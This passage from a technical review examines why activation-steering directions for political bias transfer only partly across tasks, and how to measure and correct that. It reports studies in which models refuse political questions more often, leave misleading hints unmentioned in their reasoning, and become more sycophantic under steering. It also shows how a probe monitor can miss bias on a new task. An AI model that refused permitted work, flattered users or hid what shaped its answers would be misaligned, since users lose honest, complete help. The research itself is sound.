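| Clockwise over counterclockwise | 0.585 | 0.627–0.662 | 0.455–0.525 |
| Starboard over port | 0.468 | 0.580–0.619 | 0.349–0.469 |
| East over west | 0.500 | 0.497–0.503 | 0.498–0.502 |

The word "right" is probably the only link between economic policy and starboard, the right-hand side of a ship. East is on the right of most maps, so a general preference for the right-hand side might have shifted the answers about east too. Graham and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect may be shallow.

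The east–west comparison is a weaker control than it seems. All seven rates are within 0.003 of one half, closer than independent coin tosses would usually come even with all 8,000 answers in the test. The models may have given each question the same answer nearly every time, leaving little room for a shift. In a replication with Gemma 3 12B, the political shifts were smaller and the results on a test of literal left and right moved by at most 0.024, so the effect on physical directions may not be general.

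Part of the shift to the right on other subjects evidently came from another cue, the academic tone of the right-leaning economics answers. When Graham and colleagues rewrote those answers in an ordinary chatbot's tone but kept the content, the average shift over ten other subjects fell from about 0.20 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so these results do not show that a direction found in the original model contains the same associations. The associations can differ, as on criminal justice, where fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on right-leaning economics moved it to the right by 0.31, while putting five of the training examples in the prompt moved it to the left by 0.11. The name-reversal test gives more direct evidence that political directions include other information, because names alone supplied much of the signal.

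Researchers can test a suspected cue by varying it independently of the trait. For formality, they would need four sets of texts, formal and informal ones from each side. With m for the average activation of each set, the trait direction is

θ = ½[(m_cons,formal − m_lib,formal) + (m_cons,informal − m_lib,informal)]

Formality is the same within each bracket, so its average contribution cancels. If this direction steers the target task better than the original did, formality was interfering. If it does no better, the problem is something else, possibly another cue that nobody balanced. Asking a steered model about clockwise and starboard would be an easy way to look for such unexpected associations.

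What counts as a cue or an extra dimension depends partly on how the trait is defined. Most people would count views on abortion as part of American conservatism and a taste for country music as a cue, but churchgoing could be either. Researchers have to decide what the trait includes before they can say whether a direction contains too much or too little.

### Activations that move while the output stays put

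Steering sometimes changes the activation as intended but hardly changes the answer. In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) compared chain-of-thought reasoning, where the model writes out its steps in words before answering, with latent reasoning, where it feeds an internal vector back in as the next input instead of writing the steps as text. They trained versions of Llama-3.1 8B and Llama-2 7B for each method and steered them with difference-of-means vectors for political stance, sentiment and truthfulness.

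For political stance, they measured how many standard deviations the activation shifted. They also measured how much more likely the model became to begin its answer with a word that fitted the target stance than with one that fitted the original stance.

| Political stance | Llama-3.1, written | Llama-3.1, latent | Llama-2, written | Llama-2, latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in activation, standard deviations | 11.93 | 13.43 | 1.26 | 1.62 |
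| Change in first word, percentage points | 2.10 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| Answers with the target stance, best setting | 14.0% | 4.0% | 25.0% | 17.0% |

The activations moved slightly further in latent reasoning, but the output changed much less. Probes could still detect the stance there, so the information was still present. In a further test with pushes in both directions, the response in latent reasoning across the three subjects was 27 to 70 times weaker for Llama-3.1 and 9 to 14 times weaker for Llama-2.

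The paper reports that latent reasoning keeps only 1 to 5 per cent of the change in the first word. This holds for Llama-3.1, but the figures for Llama-2 work out at 5 to 57 per cent. The written and latent versions also have different weights, so the form of reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. Even with written reasoning, a shift of 12 standard deviations moved the first-word measure by just 2.1 percentage points. Few answers may begin with a word that reveals a stance, and the measure would then miss changes later in the text.

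Ordinary models can show a similar gap. Sadeghi and Becker steered three of them towards "I don't know" on factual questions they had answered wrongly. They called a wrong answer confident if it appeared in at least four of five further samples, and uncertain if it appeared in at most two. With the same direction and strength for both kinds of error, steering raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points for uncertain errors but only 5, 4 and 2 for confident ones. Steering may likewise have less effect on a vote for a familiar candidate.

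Models also differ in how they respond to steering. When Kabir and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B towards conservative answers, Gemma gave more of them and did not refuse, while Llama mostly refused more often. They then broke the activations down into narrow features, as Tam did for tweets, and found that an average political statement activated 7.3 times as many features in Gemma as in Llama. Removing 71 of Gemma's political features made it refuse more often on most topics. They conclude that Llama's refusals reflect a lack of political knowledge rather than a safety rule.

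That conclusion needs more support. Kabir and colleagues acknowledge that removing features sometimes damaged Gemma's ability to follow instructions, so removing 71 equally active features unrelated to politics would be a useful comparison. Llama's features also came from a tool trained on the base version of the model, which may have lowered the count. Studies have to count refusals separately from political lean, whatever causes them.

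To find where the effect disappears, researchers could record the projection just after the push and again in the last layers, along with the log-odds of the answers. If the projection fades between the two points, that suggests later layers undo the push. If it persists but the log-odds do not change, the answer does not depend on that part of the activation. To complete the test, researchers could steer with the target task's own direction, as proposed earlier for voting.

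### Directions that are unreliable on their own task

A direction may work poorly even on new prompts from its source task. According to Braun's description of 2024 work by Tan and colleagues, steering had the intended effect on average for many behaviours but often had no effect, or the opposite effect, on individual prompts. Some behaviours did not respond at all, and changing the prompt could make a working direction fail.

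Braun looked for the cause in the activations of Llama-2-7b-chat, using 36 sets of two-choice questions. Each pair of opposite answers gives one difference between activations, and the steering direction is the average of these differences. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering direction.

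He also compared seven ways of writing the prompts used to find the directions. The resulting directions were clearly different but steered about equally well. Random error could explain this. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.7 with the true direction and their errors are unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.7², or 0.49. Each would still have 70 per cent of the true direction's effect.

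Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor of steering success was the signal-to-noise ratio

SNR = ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² / (V₁ + V₀)

where V₁ and V₀ are the variances within each class, summed over all coordinates. Across datasets, layers and models, it correlated with the steering effect at 0.76. In artificial data with a known true direction, it correlated at 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one.

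The arithmetic of averages explains why. With n independent examples per class, the squared error in the estimated difference of means averages (V₁ + V₀)/n. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all of this error is at right angles to the true direction, so

cosine with the true direction ≈ √(n·SNR / (n·SNR + 1))

If the true signal-to-noise ratio is 0.01, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.71 with 100 examples per class and about 0.95 with 1,000. Matched prompts can give a better estimate because variation shared by both prompts in a pair cancels. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) also starts from the premise that steering vectors estimated from samples typically deviate from the ideal direction.

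Part of the correlation in real models could come from how the SNR and the steering effect are defined. Bhattarai and Alhanai defined the steering effect as the change in the answer for each multiple of the steering vector. If they kept the vectors at their natural length, a larger difference of means would raise both the steering effect and the SNR. But the average cosine between individual differences and the steering vector, which does not depend on length, predicted success almost as well. Its correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.82 across the six models, compared with 0.69 to 0.82 for the SNR.

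More source data would distinguish random error from the other explanations. If error is the problem, adding examples should improve steering on both new source prompts and the target task. If the individual differences point in many directions because the behaviour varies from prompt to prompt, more examples will soon stop helping. Braun favours an explanation of this second kind, in which a single straight direction is too simple for some behaviours.

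Some directions fail to transfer even though they are reliable. In the risk-taking study by Kocielnik and colleagues, directions from a model's choices in one game worked well in that game but barely in the other. A high SNR does not guarantee transfer, because a cue that cleanly separates the source classes raises SNR as much as the trait does.

### How the explanations combine

The five explanations predict different results on two simple tests. The first uses the borrowed direction as a probe on the target task, and the second steers the model on the target task with that task's own difference-of-means direction.

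| Cause of weak steering | Does the borrowed direction still predict the trait? | Does the target's own direction steer well? |
|---|---|---|
| Best predictor is a poor steering direction | often | yes |
| Trait has several dimensions | in part | yes, for the part the task measures |
| Direction includes cues | only where the cues still accompany the trait | yes, if they do not also distort it |
| Output does not respond | yes | no |
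| Source direction is unreliable | weakly | yes, if estimated well |

Most of these causes can operate together, and their losses can multiply. Suppose that, because of random error, the estimated source direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the true source direction, which in turn has a cosine of 0.6 with the target's readout. If the error is unrelated to the readout, a push along the estimated direction has 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent, of the effect of an equal push along the readout. Collecting more source data could raise this to 60 per cent at most. The remaining loss might come from a missing dimension, a cue or both.

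If the output does not respond to a borrowed direction at all, the other causes of poor transfer cannot be detected. The direction could be noisy, incomplete and full of cues, and correcting these faults would not change the answer. If the output responds partly, any of those causes could be present.

Random error and a poorly chosen steering direction cannot fully explain the weaker effect on Llama-2's votes, since either should have weakened the effect on its essays too. The votes may depend on a different part of the trait, be affected by cues in the direction, or change little under any steering.

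## What partial transfer means for steering

Someone who steers a model to remove a political lean has to choose a direction and a strength. If the direction comes from another task, the strength that worked there may be too weak for the new task, and raising it can overcorrect the model on the original task.

### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the effect of the borrowed direction on the target task divided by the effect of the target task's own direction at equal strength. Suppose a developer has found a political direction using essays and wants to use it to steer the model's news summaries. Raters score both kinds of text from −2 (liberal) to 2 (conservative), and the developer measures how far each unit of steering strength shifts the average score.

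| Direction added (invented numbers) | Shift in essays | Shift in news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| From essays | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| From news summaries | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The transfer ratio from essays to summaries is 0.04/0.10, or 0.4. To shift the summaries by 0.5, the developer needs a strength of 12.5 with the essay direction, but only 5 with the summary direction.

Subtracting the random effect from both numbers lowers the ratio to 0.03/0.09, or 0.33. Subtracting makes sense if random pushes tend to move the score in the same direction, as they did in the cognitive-bias experiments. If they raise the score as often as they lower it, their average effect is zero. The 0.01 would then only be a measure of how large an effect can arise by chance, and the developer should not subtract it.

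A ratio measured at one steering strength may not hold at another. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) studied a similar ratio, dividing a direction's effect when the model works as an agent with tools by its effect in ordinary chat. As the strength varied, the ratio ranged from 0.067 to 1.108 in Llama-3.1 8B and from 0.835 to 10.05 in one experiment with Qwen2.5 7B. The range included 1 in all five cases that Pinto could score, so the same direction seemed to have a stronger effect in the agent than in chat at some strengths and a weaker one at others.

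When steering effects level off, the relative effect of a direction borrowed from another task can change with steering strength. Suppose steering can shift the summaries by at most 1, and the shift at strength s is s²/(s² + m²), where m is the strength that produces half the maximum. If m is 5 for the summaries' own direction and 12.5 for the borrowed one, the borrowed direction has 0.18 times the effect of the summaries' own direction at a strength of 2, and 0.83 times at a strength of 25. But it always needs 2.5 times the strength to produce the same shift.

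Pinto compares the steering strengths at which each response curve is halfway up. From chat to the agent, this strength fell from 33.0 to 20.6 for the Qwen model and rose from 4.8 to 5.9 for Llama. The increase for Llama is less certain, because the interval for the change included zero when Pinto left out the highest strengths.

### One strength for two tasks

Suppose the essays and the summaries both start with a liberal lean of −0.5, and the developer applies the essay direction to everything the model writes. If the effects are linear, the scores change as follows.

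| Steering strength | Essays | News summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4.2 | 0.00 | −0.33 |
| 6.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 12.5 | +1.00 | 0.00 |

A developer who tested only the essays would choose a strength of 4.2 and report that the liberal lean was gone, although two-thirds of it would remain in the summaries. Removing it from the summaries takes a strength of 12.5, which shifts the essays by 1.5 and gives them a conservative lean twice as large as their original liberal one. The best compromise, 6.25, halves the size of both leans, but the essays then lean conservative while the summaries still lean liberal.

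Steering only while the model writes summaries would protect the essays, but the system would have to recognise the task, which is hard when a user asks for a summary and an opinion in the same message.

### Why stronger pushes cost fluency

Adding a steering direction to an activation both turns the activation and changes its length. Suppose the activation has length 20 and is at right angles to the steering direction. Adding a vector of length 5 in that direction turns the activation by 14 degrees and lengthens it by 3 per cent, while adding one of length 12.5 turns it by 32 degrees and lengthens it by 18 per cent.

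Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated steering's effect on the direction of activations from its effect on their length in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Scaling all activations to the same length made little difference to how well probes detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, and length alone predicted almost nothing, so the change in direction seems to carry the concept.

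The length of the activations still affected fluency. When the researchers turned activations strongly but kept their original length, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, could rise sharply. Letting the activations grow by 20 per cent reduced perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8, with little change in the steering effect. The researchers suggest that a fixed length leaves less room for other information. In the example, scaling the activation back to length 20 would shrink everything else in it by 3 per cent after the push of 5, but by 15 per cent after the push of 12.5.

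Limits on side effects protect only the abilities that researchers measure. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) steered four models of seven or eight billion parameters on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. One set of steering strengths was limited to those that kept losses on three general tests within 3 percentage points. At those strengths, perplexity still rose by 6.6 per cent on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points. Only 14 of the 56 drops in GSM8K accuracy were statistically significant, since the test had 64 questions. Stronger steering, relative to the size of the activations, was associated with larger losses in predicting text.

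A direction learned on one task can therefore make another task's output incoherent before it produces the intended shift. If the news summaries become incoherent above a strength of 8, the essay direction can shift them by at most 0.32, while a direction learned from the summaries can shift them by 0.5 at a strength well below 8.

### How to test a transfer

When a direction found on one task fails to steer a model on another, the direction may be poor or the second task may resist steering. Researchers can distinguish these cases by finding a direction on each of several tasks and applying every direction to every task. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) built two such grids in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. They gave models exam questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and steered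 the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning. The tasks were four kinds of hint in one grid and three sets of questions in the other.

The effect of steering with a direction borrowed from another task depended mainly on the target task. Across the two grids, this effect correlated at 0.87 and 0.97 with the effect of the target's own direction, but at only 0.11 and 0.22 with how well the borrowed direction worked on its source task. Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in the largest model, Gemma 3 12B, by 26 percentage points on one set of questions and by 6 and 10 points on the other two.

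The cosine between directions can help decide which pairs to test first. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) found better transfer between topics whose learned directions were more similar. The relationship was much weaker in Raj's 1,176 measurements of how steering one behaviour changed another, with a rank correlation of 0.29 between cosine and effect.

The next step is to divide each task's items into separate sets for finding the direction, choosing the layer and strength, and running the final test. Raj fixed every setting before the final test, and the average steering effect was almost the same on the selection items (0.125) as on the final ones (0.124). The limits on lost ability were less reliable. With a permitted loss of 1 percentage point, only 9 of 24 settings passed on both behaviour and ability, compared with 40 of 55 at 3 points. In a transfer test, researchers must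 also avoid using the target task's test items to choose the layer.

Researchers should steer at several strengths in both directions and fit a slope over the range where the response is roughly linear. Resampling the items gives a confidence interval for each slope and for their ratio, which is often much less certain than the slopes. For example, if slopes of 0.04 and 0.10 each have a margin of error of 0.02, and the errors are independent, the ratio could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6. If the denominator, the target's own slope, is indistinguishable from zero, the ratio has no useful meaning.

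Every entry in the grid also needs random controls. Raj used three kinds. The first was random directions of the same length as the learned ones, and the second was directions derived from the same examples with the labels shuffled. The third was random directions scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the learned direction did. This third comparison is the strictest, because directions of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts. The average effect of all three kinds was close to zero.

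Nguyen and colleagues list no experiments that steer with random directions, which makes their broad transfer harder to interpret. Two of their four methods gave directions almost at right angles to those from the other two, yet all four had similar effects. Tripling the steering strength also made little difference. A direction for admitting to hints would behave this way if its effect had already levelled off, but a large enough push in any direction might do the same.

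Noise in the scores can make tasks look more or less alike than they are. Nguyen and colleagues first measured the effects of borrowed and own directions on the same test items and against the same unsteered answers, which inflated the correlations between the effects. When they measured the two effects on separate halves of the items, the correlations fell to 0.41 for hints and 0.75 for question sets. After they corrected for the noise in these smaller samples, both correlations were consistent with 1, although the estimate for hints was imprecise.

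The scores also need to mean the same thing on both tasks. The transfer ratio partly avoids this problem because it compares two shifts in the same target score. But the claim that a push moves essays three times as far as summaries requires the scores to use the same unit on both tasks. The developer could check this by having the raters score essays and summaries of known slant and seeing whether equal slants receive equal scores.

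The final check is for side effects, including refusals, incoherent text and changes in abilities that weren't used to choose the steering strength. It should cover free-form answers even if the main test uses multiple choice. In Raj's experiments, sycophancy in free-form answers was rated 1.35 with negative steering, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering, on a scale from 0 to 4. Hallucination rose from 1.86 without steering to about 2.08 with steering in either direction. A language model gave these ratings, and Raj did not check them against human judgements.

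### Comparing the remedies

The most direct remedy is to use a separate direction for each task. In the example, this reduces the necessary strength from 12.5 to 5, but it requires labelled examples from every task and doesn't help with tasks that nobody anticipated.

Another option is to add several directions at once. If their effects add up, the developer can find strengths a and b for the essay and summary directions that shift both tasks by 0.5:

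0.12a + 0.03b = 0.5

0.04a + 0.10b = 0.5

The solution is a push of about 3.2 along the essay direction and 3.7 along the summary direction. Even if the two directions were identical, the combined push would be 6.9, well below 12.5. In the risk-taking experiments, a pair of directions controlled choices and self-report almost independently, which supports the general idea. But the method still requires measuring a slope for every task it is meant to correct.

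In *Bias Beyond Borders*, Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared these remedies for political bias in two models with seven billion parameters. Combining directions from several layers reduced the models' lean on the Political Compass Test more than using one layer did. A single direction worked more evenly across languages after the researchers aligned each language's activations with the English ones. However, this method also varied the steering strength with the model's confidence, so alignment may not explain the whole improvement.

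That study used the same questionnaire as both source and target, so it does not show whether the correction would carry over to writing or voting. It measured success by a fall in the absolute size of the lean, which random answers could also produce.

A direction from pooled tasks is the natural choice when the next task is unknown. A simple model shows how much pooling could help. Suppose each task's direction has length 1 and combines a part common to all tasks with a part of its own, and the separate parts are at right angles to each other and to the common one. If any two tasks' directions have a cosine of 0.4, the average of k directions has a cosine with a new task's direction of

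0.4 / √(0.4 + 0.6/k)

This gives 0.40 for one source task and 0.55 for five. The value rises because pooling removes what is specific to the source tasks, but it can never exceed 0.63 because pooling can't add what is specific to the new task.

There is still little evidence from language models. In Gemma 3 12B, the direction that Nguyen and colleagues built from all three question sets raised mentions of the hint by 15 percentage points. Directions built from a single set raised them by about 14 points on average when each was tested on its own set. Pooling the sets therefore did not weaken the effect, but the test questions came from the same three sets, so the experiment did not test the pooled direction on an unseen task.

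*DiMaS* (2026) tested steering on unseen tasks, but in models that control robots. Steering learned from several tasks, for example to slow a robot's movements, still worked on held-out tasks and on separate collections of tasks. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) suggests that steering that generalizes better may have smaller effects. It compared two ways of choosing the attention heads that supply a steering vector. One gave smaller gains, but its effects were more stable when the vector came from French or multiple-choice prompts instead of open-ended questions in English.

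Prompting does not need a direction, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) follows earlier advice to include prompting as a baseline in every comparison. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a form of steering to imitate the effect of a prompt by varying the steering strength from token to token. The method compared favourably with prompting on personas and on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, but prompting remained better on IFEval, which tests whether models follow more complex instructions.

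Prompts can transfer unevenly too. The personas that shifted models' positions on the Political Compass had only a modest effect on how the models classified hate speech. A developer should therefore test a plain instruction on the same grid of tasks as the directions. None of these studies compares all four remedies on unseen political tasks, so the choice depends mostly on what data are available. An instruction is the easiest to try, a direction per task suits a few known tasks with labels, and a pooled direction is worth testing when new tasks are likely.

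### Reading a direction as a monitor

A developer may prefer to use the direction to flag biased outputs without steering the model. Partial transfer then causes some biased outputs to go unflagged. Suppose that, on the source task, projections onto the direction average 0 for neutral texts and 3 for biased texts, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5 per cent of neutral texts and 91 per cent of biased ones.

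If the gap between the neutral and biased averages on the target task is only 40 per cent as large, biased texts average 1.2. The same threshold still flags 5 per cent of neutral texts but catches only 33 per cent of biased ones, down from 91 per cent. The AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.80, which may still sound acceptable despite the low catch rate. To catch 91 per cent again, the developer would have to lower the threshold until it flagged 56 per cent of neutral texts.

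This failure is easy to overlook because the number of false alarms does not change. Finding it requires known biased examples from the target task, and a developer with enough of those may be able to train a better monitor on them.

Pooling the training data solved this problem for the truth probes, but it does not always work. Nguyen and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model had mentioned a hint, and the pooled probes reached an AUC of only about 0.57 to 0.60. Probes for single hints reached 0.61 to 0.70 on the hardest question set and 0.71 to 0.98 on the easiest. All these probes fitted their training data perfectly, so overfitting probably explains part of the weakness.

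A developer also cannot use a monitor to evaluate steering along the monitor's own direction, because adding the direction raises the projection by construction, whether or not the text changes. The developer needs a separate measure, such as ratings of the output text.

### When a borrowed direction is still useful

Partial transfer may be enough when the aim is a modest shift the right way. Raj derived sycophancy directions from questions about language-processing research and from political questions, then tested each on the other subject. The effect had the intended sign in 14 of 16 conditions and was statistically clear in nine. In the nine conditions where steering clearly worked on the subject the direction came from, the median effect on the other subject was 46.5 per cent as large. This figure compares effects on two different sets of questions, so it is not quite a transfer ratio.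 Hallucination directions also moved answers to TruthfulQA the intended way in seven of eight conditions, without any adjustment.

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) suggests why narrow training data can have broad effects. It studied models that learn a concept from one kind of example and apply it elsewhere, and found that a single trained steering vector could produce this behaviour on a variety of tasks. It hypothesises that the original model already has a general representation of the concept, which several tasks use. The failed transfer between the two risk games shows that not every direction is shared across tasks in this way.

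A borrowed direction is most valuable when the target task has few labelled examples. Under the earlier formula for random error, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, a direction estimated from ten target examples per class has a cosine of only about 0.30 with the true one. Its expected effect is therefore about 30 per cent of the true direction's, compared with 40 per cent for the borrowed direction in the example. The target estimate matches the borrowed direction at about 19 examples per class, or fewer if matched prompts reduce the noise. Below that number, the developer would do better to keep the essay direction and use the available summaries to set its strength.
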